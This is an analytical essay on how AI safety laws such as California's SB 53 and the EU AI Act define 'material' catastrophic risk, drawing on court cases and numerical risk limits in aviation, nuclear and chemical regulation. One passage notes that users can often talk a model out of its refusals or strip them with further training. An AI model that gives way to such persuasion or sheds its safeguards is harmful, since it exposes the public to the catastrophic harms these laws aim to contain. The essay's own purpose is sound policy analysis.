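In 1976 a manufacturer called Basic began merger talks with another company. Over the next two years, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating, then agreed to the merger. Shareholders who had sold their shares in the meantime sued, because they would have received a better price by waiting. Securities law prohibits misleading statements about material facts, so the case depended on when uncertain merger talks become material. Basic wanted a clear rule that talks were not material until the two sides had agreed on the deal's price and structure.

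The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), holding that materiality depends on both the probability that the merger will happen and its importance to the company. A 10% chance of a takeover that would double the share price may be material, while a 60% chance of winning a small contract may not be. Courts judge the probability from evidence such as board resolutions and negotiations. In an AI case, the equivalent evidence might be internal test results, warnings from safety staff, or a decision to pay for extra safeguards.

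The justices did not say how much probability and importance together are enough. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, a commentary on the case, asks whether the threshold is $1 million, $10 million or some other figure. It also warns of hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an event has happened, that it was always likely. A jury that has just heard about 300 deaths may struggle to believe that the risk ever looked small.

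The petrol case began when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The EPA had found a "significant risk of harm", but the science was uncertain, and manufacturers argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. The Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (2011) describes how a panel of judges initially ruled for the manufacturers, holding that the EPA had applied the wrong standard and had too little evidence even under its own standard.

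In 1976, the full D.C. Circuit reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The majority held that the agency could assess risks and act on significant ones before anyone proved the harm. It declined to tie "endanger" to a fixed probability, reasoning that danger combines probability with severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm can endanger the public as much as a larger chance of a lesser harm. Congress endorsed this approach in 1977, when it changed the wording to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

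Both courts used a sliding scale, in which the required probability falls as the possible harm grows. Applied to SB 53, that scale would probably include model B, which has a 0.01% annual chance of contributing to a million deaths. It is less certain to include model A, which has a 2% annual chance of 60 deaths, because the harm is only just above the 50-person floor, but the probability is high enough that a court might well include it. A developer that treated every risk below 1% as immaterial would wrongly exclude model B, whose possible harm is far greater.

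### Would the same approach apply to AI?

No court appears to have interpreted "foreseeable and material" in an AI statute. California's SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, and the state's November suit against OpenAI relies on other laws, so it may not settle what the phrase means. New York will start enforcing its amended RAISE Act in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

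There is a good argument for applying *Basic*. SB 53 is largely a disclosure law, and its ban on "materially false or misleading" statements resembles the securities rule in that case. When legislators borrow a term with an established legal meaning, courts often assume they intended that meaning. A sliding scale also suits a law meant to warn the public about rare disasters.

A developer could answer that SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion already account for severity, so "material" refers only to probability, and weighing severity again would count it twice. But the thresholds set only a minimum. Harms above them range from 51 injuries to millions of deaths, and it would be strange to require the same likelihood for both. Another difference, which is harder to answer, is that securities law treats a fact as material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, whereas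 SB 53 does not specify whose view matters. An engineer, an insurer and someone living near a chemical plant could reasonably disagree about whether a risk is material.

*Ethyl* is a weaker guide to SB 53, because the judges were reviewing a decision by a public agency whose job was to protect health. Under SB 53, the developer makes the initial judgement. The latitude the court gave the EPA allowed it to act cautiously, but a company given the same latitude could use it to justify doing less.

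*Ethyl* fits the FRONTIER Act better, since a public official would make the finding and appeals would go to the same court that decided the case in 1976. But the judges would be interpreting "imminent", which requires more urgency than "endanger". Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, federal courts also no longer have to accept an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute just because it is reasonable.

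### The European approach

Article 3(2) of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but gives no number for either and no formula for combining them.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk mostly in terms of scale. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products and services that depend on the model. "Reasonably foreseeable" is a likelihood qualifier, but it applies only to the negative effects and not to an impact that comes from reach.

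The EU has no equivalent of the 50-person floor or the single-incident rule. CSIS notes that the EU's approach covers disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. The approach could also cover model C, which contributes to 200 deaths a year in separate incidents, if regulators think the total is significant enough.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. The estimate can be numerical, partly numerical or purely verbal, so no company has to calculate or publish a number. The code's examples include a score such as "moderate", a grid entry that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

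Companies normally set their criteria for acceptable risk as risk tiers, which are levels of danger. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Companies must define the tiers by what a model can do, though they may add other measures, such as risk estimates. For example, a company might place a model in a higher tier once it can guide a novice through making a known pathogen.

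The company must use tiers for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For other systemic risks, it can use different criteria if tiers would not be suitable. It must always explain how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for errors, such as when tests miss some of what a model can do. If it concludes that the risk is unacceptable, it must not go ahead.

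Under the code, a company has to estimate probability, but the cut-off is usually a capability, and only the company's explanation connects the two. Suppose two companies both call misuse "unlikely" for a model that can help novices with a pathogen, but one allows the model and the other forbids that capability. If the first means 5% a year and the second means 0.01%, the company allowing the model has estimated a risk 500 times higher, and readers can't tell this from the word "unlikely".

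The European Commission is the main check. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to begin enforcing them on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models released before the duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The code is voluntary, so a company that has not signed it can show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements. The enforcement powers are four months old, so companies have had little chance to learn what kind of explanation the Commission will reject.

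### The costs of flexibility

The best reason to use words is that judges and regulators can adapt them to the facts. A judge can require a lower probability for a pandemic than for an accident at one factory, and can consider new evidence without waiting for legislators to change a figure. A regulator can also act when experts agree that a danger is serious but disagree about whether its annual chance is 0.1% or 3%. If the law set a fixed probability, applying it would depend on resolving that disagreement.

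The same openness makes decisions hard to predict. In *Ethyl*, judges on the same court disagreed about whether the statute allowed the EPA to act, and the case was decided by one vote. Regulators can also be slow to settle such questions. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, a reportable incident still had no settled definition. Khan has the same concern about OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal AI law, which uses "severe risk" in its provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability but never defines it.

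Vague wording can also put honest companies at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies have nearly identical models and both estimate a 0.3% annual chance of a major attack. One decides that the risk is "material" and publishes a summary of it, while the other decides that it is not and publishes nothing. The public will probably conclude that the first company's model is more dangerous. That company may then interpret "material" more narrowly next time, particularly if the attorney general has not challenged its rival.

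A developer has an incentive to read the word narrowly before release, but hindsight may lead a court to read it broadly after a disaster. A company could therefore face too little pressure while it can still prevent the harm, and a stricter standard than it expected afterwards. The risk of being judged later should encourage some caution, but SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company with billions in revenue, so most of the deterrence would have to come from other lawsuits.

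Drafters could reduce these problems without choosing a probability. They could write the sliding scale into the definition, so that a lower likelihood is enough when the possible harm is greater. Courts would then not have to decide whether *Basic* or *Ethyl* applies. Drafters could also require each developer to publish how it interprets "material", with examples of a risk it would only just include and one it would only just exclude. The attorney general could compare the companies' answers and challenge an unusually narrow one before anyone was hurt.

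## Numerical risk limits in other safety regulation

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants have used numerical probabilities for decades, and most also kept verbal descriptions of likelihood. In aviation, the binding rule uses phrases such as "extremely improbable", and separate guidance assigns a number to each phrase.

### One in a billion per flight hour

Before a company can sell a new airliner in the United States, it must convince the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that dangerous system failures are rare enough. The FAA's current rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), sorts failures by severity and requires a lower likelihood for each more severe category.

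| Severity | What the failure could do | Required likelihood | What the phrase means | Guidance figure per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | "Remote" | Several times across a number of aircraft of the type | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | "Extremely remote" | A few times in the life of the whole fleet | 1 in 10 million |
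| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | "Extremely improbable" | Never expected in the life of the whole fleet | 1 in a billion |

The figures in the last column come from an FAA advisory circular, which describes one acceptable way to comply and is not binding. Koessler and colleagues take the one-in-a-billion figure from the circular's 1988 edition.

Regulators originally derived it from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures accounted for roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share of the total:

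1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Because the limit applies to each failure separately, the total risk can be much higher. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a total of 90 million hours. A failure exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of ever happening in that fleet, which fits the phrase "extremely improbable" fairly well. If 100 different failures were all at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be nine.

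To show compliance, a manufacturer works out what would happen if each system failed, rates the severity, and combines the failure rates of the parts to estimate the probability of failure. If two hydraulic pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, provided the failures are independent. That figure is invalid if a single problem, such as contaminated fluid, can stop both pumps.

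Partly for this reason, the FAA doesn't rely on probability alone, but also requires that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, however reliable the part. During the 2024 rulemaking, Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator asked the FAA to exclude single faults from a related rule on aircraft structures if the manufacturer could show they were extremely improbable. The FAA refused, saying this would reduce safety.

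The binding rule does contain one probability limit, which covers faults that stay hidden for many flights and become catastrophic only when a second part fails. For these pairs, the combined probability of the hidden faults must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Bombardier and Garmin also wanted the FAA to move its verbal definitions into guidance, where it could change them more easily, but the FAA kept them in the rule.

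Older parts of the same regulations show why definitions help. Two sections on engines and propellers still use "extremely remote" in its original sense, which is what "extremely improbable" means today. In current guidance, the probabilities given for the two phrases differ by a factor of 100.

### What went wrong on the 787 and the 737 MAX

Boeing calculated that a battery on its 787 airliner would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. This happened twice in two weeks in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours in total. At the calculated rate, the chance of even one such event by then was about 1%. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that the FAA give its engineers guidance and training on checking the assumptions and data behind assessments of new technology. The FAA included such guidance with its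 2024 rule.

The more serious mistake on the 737 MAX was in the severity rating. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down automatically, using readings from one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the two resulting crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the problem within seconds. The guidance figure for a major failure is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, and a single fault is allowed to cause one. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10,000 times stricter, and the FAA's long-standing policy on single faults would have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor.

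Investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests of its assumption about pilots did not reproduce the faulty sensor, which set off several alarms at once. Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but some documents FAA engineers relied on still gave the lower figure.

Between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix, about 15 more fatal accidents would occur over the lifetime of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software, and in the meantime ordered airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure. Even with a numerical estimate, a regulator may still have to judge how urgently to act.

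Airliners are still extremely safe, but it is hard to attribute much of that to the one-in-a-billion figure. Backup systems, inspections and public investigation of every serious accident would have helped even without it.

### The US nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started developing numerical goals after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which part of a reactor's core melted. It adopted them in August 1986, in a policy statement whose guiding principle was that nuclear power should not add significantly to the other risks people face. Two "quantitative health objectives" interpret "significantly" as 0.1%:

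- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in any other kind of accident.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

The NRC put the ordinary risks at about 5 in 10,000 a year for accidents and 2 in 1,000 a year for cancer. The objectives therefore work out as

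0.001 × 5/10,000 = 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death

0.001 × 2/1,000 = 1 in 500,000 a year for fatal cancer

To compare a plant with these figures, engineers have to estimate how often its core would melt, how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it and how quickly people would leave. The NRC uses two simpler measures as substitutes. Core damage should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation per reactor, and a large release before people can evacuate should occur less than once in 100,000 years. Operators estimate both with a probabilistic risk assessment, which adds up the frequencies of thousands of possible sequences of equipment failures and human errors.

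The Commission also tried to limit the chance of a "large release" to one in a million per reactor-year, but it never settled what counted as large. The NRC's *Risk Metrics for Operating New Reactors* (2009) says staff could not find a simple definition without making the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. In 1993 the Commission voted unanimously to stop trying to define the term.

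*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, says US operators have to demonstrate the core-damage figure and gives France's limit as ten times stricter. The NRC, however, uses the US figure as a benchmark. A reactor whose estimated annual chance of core damage rises to 1 in 8,000 has not broken its licence, which depends on detailed engineering rules and on the NRC's judgement that the public has "adequate protection". The figure matters most when an operator wants to change something. Under NRC guidance from 1998, staff will normally consider a change that raises the annual chance of core damage by no more than 1 in 100,000, if the total stays below 1 in 10,000.

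### The dispute over Part 53

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules suited to new kinds of reactors. NRC staff drafted a set called Part 53 that made the health objectives binding. Staff had recommended years earlier that every new plant meet the objectives, a proposal the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2005) discussed in its *Report on Two Policy Issues Related to New Plant Licensing*.

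Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, objected to the draft. His *Quantitative Health Objectives in a Performance-based Regulation* (2022) opposed turning the goals into a test for individual plants. The institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* later argued that nobody could comply, because the health effects are too small to measure while a plant is running.

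The effects are small. Suppose 100,000 people live within ten miles of a plant. About 200 of them die of cancer each year, and the objective allows the plant to add 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years. No health survey could detect that increase, but the figure could still work as a design limit, because engineers check a design by calculation before anyone builds it. The one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft works the same way.

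In March 2024 the NRC's commissioners rejected binding numerical risk limits. In their decision memorandum, they told staff to require each applicant to propose its own measure of the plant's total risk and explain the method and assumptions behind it. In comments published with the votes, one commissioner called it inappropriate to write specific risk numbers into the rule and pointed out that the Commission had long treated them as policy goals.

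The revised proposal then drew criticism from people who wanted more certainty. The NRC (2026) published its replies to 915 comments. One commenter wanted the health objectives restored because they put human health above efficiency. Another thought the vague wording would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. A third predicted that companies would use the health objectives anyway, since the NRC had taken years to develop its own measures and no applicant could develop one and get it approved during a single application. That commenter also complained that the rule could hold similar plants to different standards.

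The NRC replied that the objectives remained one acceptable option, that applicants could propose others, and that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, had also accepted in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) that a risk measure could not prove adequate protection by itself.

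The final text of the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53* gives no probability for a plant's total risk. Instead, the applicant's measures must meet targets that the NRC finds acceptable and that "provide an appropriate level of safety". A neighbouring section sets a numerical limit, but only on the size of the harm. In the accidents that a plant's main safety systems must handle, a person at the site boundary must not receive more than 25 rem of radiation in any two-hour period.

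In August 2026 the NRC published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), that describes measures and targets its staff would accept. The commissioners kept the numbers out of the binding rule, but applicants will probably still rely on the figures in guidance, much as aircraft makers do.

### Nuclear estimates after Fukushima

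At a core-damage rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the world's roughly 440 reactors would have one accident about every 23 years. By March 2011, when a tsunami hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years in total. The expected number of accidents at that rate was 1.45, but there were three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

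This record is consistent with the figure. If accidents happened independently at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of three or more by 2011 was about 18%. The record is much harder to reconcile with 1 in 100,000, a typical result of operators' own assessments. At that rate, the expected number of accidents was 0.15, and the chance of three or more was about 1 in 2,000. The comparison is rough, since the American goal never applied to Soviet or Japanese reactors and Chernobyl's design was unusually dangerous. It still suggests that many estimates were too low for the world's reactors as a whole.

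Five cores melted in the three accidents, so counting cores instead of accidents would make the record look worse. But the three meltdowns at Fukushima were not independent, because the same tsunami flooded backup generators and electrical equipment at several reactors. Probabilistic studies of the plant had concentrated on equipment failures inside it.

Fukushima also showed that the American health objectives leave out some of the harm a nuclear accident can cause. Nobody died of acute radiation exposure, and any increase in cancer is likely to be too small to detect. But more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes, and local officials attribute over 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and the hardship that followed. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. A plant could meet both health objectives and still carry a serious risk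 of that kind of disaster. SB 53's $1 billion test would at least cover the property damage.

### Benzene and "significant" risk

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA assumed that no level of exposure was safe and set the limit at the lowest level it thought employers could achieve. It did not estimate how many deaths the change would prevent, and the industry sued.

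The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. No opinion had a majority, but Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that OSHA must first show that existing exposure creates a "significant" risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. He declined to fix a number between the two, and wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket".

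The two examples differ by a factor of a million, so they leave most of the hard cases open. OSHA adopted the higher one as a benchmark, and treats a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a 45-year working life, or about 1 in 45,000 a year, as clearly significant. For benzene, OSHA eventually estimated 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers at the old limit and 10 per 1,000 at the new one, which it had first set in 1978 and reissued in 1987.

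Even at the new limit, the estimated risk was ten times the benchmark. This was lawful because OSHA may act only if a risk is "significant", but how much protection it then requires depends on what employers can feasibly achieve.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, objected that OSHA sometimes has to protect workers before the evidence is good enough to quantify the danger. The nine-year delay lends his objection some support. In the leaded petrol case four years earlier, the D.C. Circuit had let the EPA act on uncertain science. The benzene decision put a heavier burden on the regulator, although Stevens allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions and did not require anything close to scientific certainty.

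### Fifty deaths at an industrial site

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses a casualty threshold similar to SB 53's but adds a limit on frequency. Its 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. At that rate, a site would have about a 2% chance of such an accident in a century. The HSE threshold counts only deaths, whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries.

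The figure comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames estuary, where the HSE studied the refineries and gas stores around 1980. The HSE later used the level of risk that society had apparently been willing to tolerate there as a guide for other sites. That is a better explanation than California has given for its figures, although not all the island's residents agreed that they had accepted the risk.

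Even when a site is below the limit, British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The HSE's numbers show where this duty is most and least demanding. Nuclear regulation uses the same structure. Koessler and colleagues report that a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Behrens and Özcan explain that for risks between these levels, the operator has to justify not reducing the risk further, and the regulator judges each case individually.

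A British site must produce a safety report once it holds a set amount of a dangerous substance, which for chlorine is 25 tonnes. Like the computing limits in AI law, this is a crude measure that anyone can check. The company estimates how often accidents might happen only later, in the report itself, so it cannot avoid the assessment by declaring an accident unlikely.

The system still failed to anticipate the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, in December 2005. A petrol tank overflowed, and the vapour exploded with far more force than standard models predicted. Planners had not considered an explosion of that kind credible at such a site. It injured 43 people and caused about £1 billion in losses but killed nobody, largely because it happened early on a Sunday morning. A limit on accidents with 50 deaths therefore did not cover it, whatever its expected frequency.

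### Limits that tighten with the death toll

The HSE's limit is a single point, and treats an accident that kills 50 people in the same way as one that kills 5,000. An F-N criterion replaces the point with a curve. N is a number of deaths and F is the yearly frequency of accidents with *at least* that many. The Netherlands formerly used this guideline for industrial sites, starting at ten deaths:

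F(N) ≤ 10⁻³ / N² a year

For ten deaths the limit is 10⁻³/100, which is 10⁻⁵ or 1 in 100,000 a year. For 50 deaths it is 10⁻³/2,500, which is 4 × 10⁻⁷ or 1 in 2.5 million a year. The limit becomes 100 times stricter when the number of deaths is ten times higher.

Suppose a chemical plant could have three kinds of accident. To test the plant against a numerical risk limit, an engineer keeps a running total of their frequencies, starting with the deadliest, because an accident that kills 200 people also counts as one that kills at least 50.

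| Deaths (N) | Frequency of this accident, per million years | Frequency of N or more deaths | Dutch limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.34 | 10 | Within the limit |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.4 | Within the limit |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.025 | Over the limit |

The plant exceeds the limit because of its rarest accident. If the limit tightened in proportion to N, the product of frequency and deaths would stay constant along the curve. Because it tightens with N², that product falls from 100 deaths per million years at N = 10 to 10 at N = 100. This reflects a value judgement that one accident killing 100 people is worse than ten accidents killing ten each. There are decent reasons for that judgement, since a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community.

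At 50 deaths, the Dutch figure was 500 times stricter than the British one, partly because the HSE's figure marks a level that is almost never tolerable, while Dutch authorities could exceed theirs if they gave reasons. After a fireworks depot in Enschede exploded in 2000 and killed 23 people, the Dutch government set a separate, legally binding limit of 1 in a million a year on the risk of death for a person living near a site. Inquiries found that the depot held more powerful fireworks than its licence allowed, so any calculation based on the licence would have understated the danger. In 2024 a new planning law replaced the F-N guideline with zones around hazardous sites where authorities must consider extra protection.

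F-N criteria can also fail a plant that has fewer expected deaths than one that passes. The plant in the table has 73 expected deaths per million years and fails. A second plant, whose only possible accident kills ten people and has an expected frequency of 9.5 per million years, has 95 expected deaths over the same period and passes. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander criticised this kind of inconsistency in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997). Someone who thinks large disasters are disproportionately bad may accept this result, but the first plant would fail even if it exceeded the limit only trivially at N = 200 and posed no other risk.

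Both approaches work poorly for very large disasters. A 1-in-10,000 annual chance of a million deaths, the risk from model B in the earlier comparison, is below the HSE's single limit. The Dutch formula, if extended to a million deaths, would allow only one such event in a quadrillion years, and no assessment could show that a risk is that low.

### Where the numbers sit and what supports them

| Regime | Main figure | Where it appears | Stricter for worse harm? | Main evidence |
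|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Guidance | Yes, in three steps | Part failures and accidents over many millions of flight hours |
| US nuclear | 1 in 10,000 core-damage events per reactor-year | Policy and guidance | Partly; early releases have a lower limit | Many equipment failures, few damaged cores |
| US workplace health | 1 in 1,000 over a working life | An example in a court opinion, then agency practice | No | Disease among exposed workers |
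| UK industrial sites | 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 or more deaths | Guidance | No, at this single point | Leaks and equipment failures; a study of one area |
| Dutch industrial sites, formerly | 10⁻³/N² a year | Guideline that authorities had to consider | Yes, with the square of the deaths | Leaks and equipment failures |

None of these main figures is in a statute. Legislators mostly chose words such as "adequate protection" and "reasonably practicable" and left the numbers to agencies, which could revise them without a new law. But a figure in guidance may be hard to enforce. Some binding regulations do contain probabilities, including the FAA's 1 in 1,000 for hidden faults and the rocket-launch limits described earlier.

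Congress also wrote a probability into the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. The EPA must consider stricter standards for an industry if its emissions of a cancer-causing pollutant leave the most exposed person with a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more. That figure triggers a review but does not set the final limit. After weighing costs and other factors, the EPA has often accepted risks up to about 100 times higher. One commenter on Part 53 cited the Act as a precedent for nuclear safety, but the NRC replied that the Act did not change the agency's authority to set standards.

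Most of these regimes use probability to set a safety standard, not to decide what the rules cover. An aircraft maker has to identify a catastrophic failure before it can show that the failure is rare enough, and a chemical company has to write a safety report because of what it stores. Under the American benzene and air pollution rules, however, the estimated risk determines whether the regulator must or may act. In both cases the agency makes the estimate, so a company can't escape regulation just by calculating a low number.

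The regulators also had a lot of data on small failures, even where disasters were rare. Nuclear engineers could test pumps and valves thousands of times, and chemical companies kept records of leaking pipes. Both could then combine these failure rates to estimate how often a disaster would happen. The method did worst where the technology was new, as with the 787's batteries, or where one cause disabled several safeguards, as at Fukushima.

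Almost all of this evidence concerns accidents. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1986 nuclear goals because it had no good way to estimate how often it would happen. Part 53 does not require plants to have special protection against attacks by enemies of the United States, and for other attackers the NRC specifies the kind of assault that guards must be able to defeat. Even the industries that have used numerical limits longest have seldom applied them to deliberate harm, and several of the AI disasters covered by SB 53 would begin with someone who intends to cause harm.

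## Fixing a probability such as 1%

A legislator could replace "foreseeable and material" with a number by defining a catastrophic risk as at least a 1% chance that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. This definition leaves seven questions open, and the same model can fall above or below the 1% threshold depending on how they are answered.

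### What the clause must specify

Suppose a developer estimates that its new model, with its safeguards working, adds 0.6 percentage points to the chance that someone carries out a biological attack with more than 50 casualties in the coming year. The model also adds 0.5 points to the chance of a cyberattack on that scale, and the developer's two older models each add 0.3 points to the chance of such a biological attack. If these dangers are independent, the short clause could produce any of these results.

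| Question | Reading that leaves the new model out | Reading that brings it in |
|---|---|---|
| Which events? | Biological attacks: 0.6% | Biological attacks and cyberattacks: 1.1% |
| Over what period? | One year: 0.6% | Three years: 1.8% |
| Which models? | The new one: 0.6% | All three: 1.2% |
| Before or after safeguards? | After: 0.6% | Before: 6% |
| Added or total risk? | Added by the model: 0.6 points | Chance of such an attack from any source: 2.6% |
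| Whose estimate? | The developer's: 0.6% | An outside evaluator's: 2% |
| How sure must the estimator be? | Best estimate: 0.6% | Top of the plausible range: 3% |

A drafter can specify the events and the period in a few words, but deciding whether the probability should account for safeguards is harder. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because users can often talk a model out of its refusals or remove them with further training. There is another reason to ignore safeguards when the probability determines what the law covers. If the threshold is 1%, filters cut the chance from 6% to 0.6%, and the law uses the lower figure, the developer no longer has to disclose the danger or the filters that contain it.

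A developer can't prevent attacks that would happen anyway, so it seems fair to count only the risk its model adds. That amount depends on what the model is compared with, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines. Suppose a developer compares each new model with the one before, and each adds 0.5 percentage points of risk. No release reaches 1%, but after ten releases the risk has risen by 5 points. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, especially for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them. Company frameworks have allowed similar reasoning. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic wrote in its framework that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

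A definition that fixes a probability such as 1% would also have to state whose estimate counts. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends that independent evaluators publish their own assessment of the risk and say whether they disagree with the developer's. If one estimate were 0.6% and the other 2%, only the second would meet a 1% threshold.

Even "best estimate" is ambiguous. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the chance is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% possibility that it is really 10%. The most likely value is 0.1%, while the average is

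0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%

which is over the line. Raman and colleagues describe two tests for measurements of how much a model helps an attacker. A developer can check whether the average is below the threshold, or whether the top of the confidence interval is. The second test is stricter. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they would have the developer run a larger study.

A fuller clause might read:

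> "Catastrophic risk" means a probability of at least 1% that, in any 12-month period, the developer's frontier models will together contribute to at least one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people through a listed pathway and would not have happened without the models. The developer must estimate this probability for all such incidents combined and without counting safeguards. The risk is catastrophic unless an independent evaluator is at least 95% confident that the probability is below 1%.

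This version answers all seven questions, though a legislature could reasonably answer any of them the other way.

### Who has proposed a number

No enacted AI law appears to define catastrophic risk with a numerical probability. Koessler and colleagues point out that, under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, measures against systemic risk should take account of its severity and probability, but Article 56 gives no figure.

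Companies have also avoided probabilities. Anthropic's framework keeps the phrase "foreseeable and material" to decide which risks count, and one of its options would let an agency seek restrictions on models that pose a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed 12 company frameworks, and none expresses the company's risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. The framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, quantifies severity as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but does not combine it with a probability.

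Researchers have mostly written probability thresholds as templates, with the figures left blank. Koessler and colleagues suggest a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Raman and colleagues also use placeholders, such as a "z% increase" in the likelihood of losing control of a model.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, argues in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) that the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He starts from an acceptable chance of nuclear meltdown of one in ten million a year. PC Gamer quotes him putting the acceptable chance of extinction closer to one in 100 million a year.

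Russell's nuclear figure is much stricter than the American benchmark for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Applying the same reasoning to that benchmark would give an extinction limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. Even the looser limit is 1,000 times stricter than 1%.

Russell also said that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That ratio fits a 10% chance of extinction spread over a century, which is about 0.1% a year. If the 10% applied to the next decade, the systems would exceed his limit by roughly ten times as much. People often estimate extinction risk without giving a time period, and those estimates can't be compared with an annual limit.

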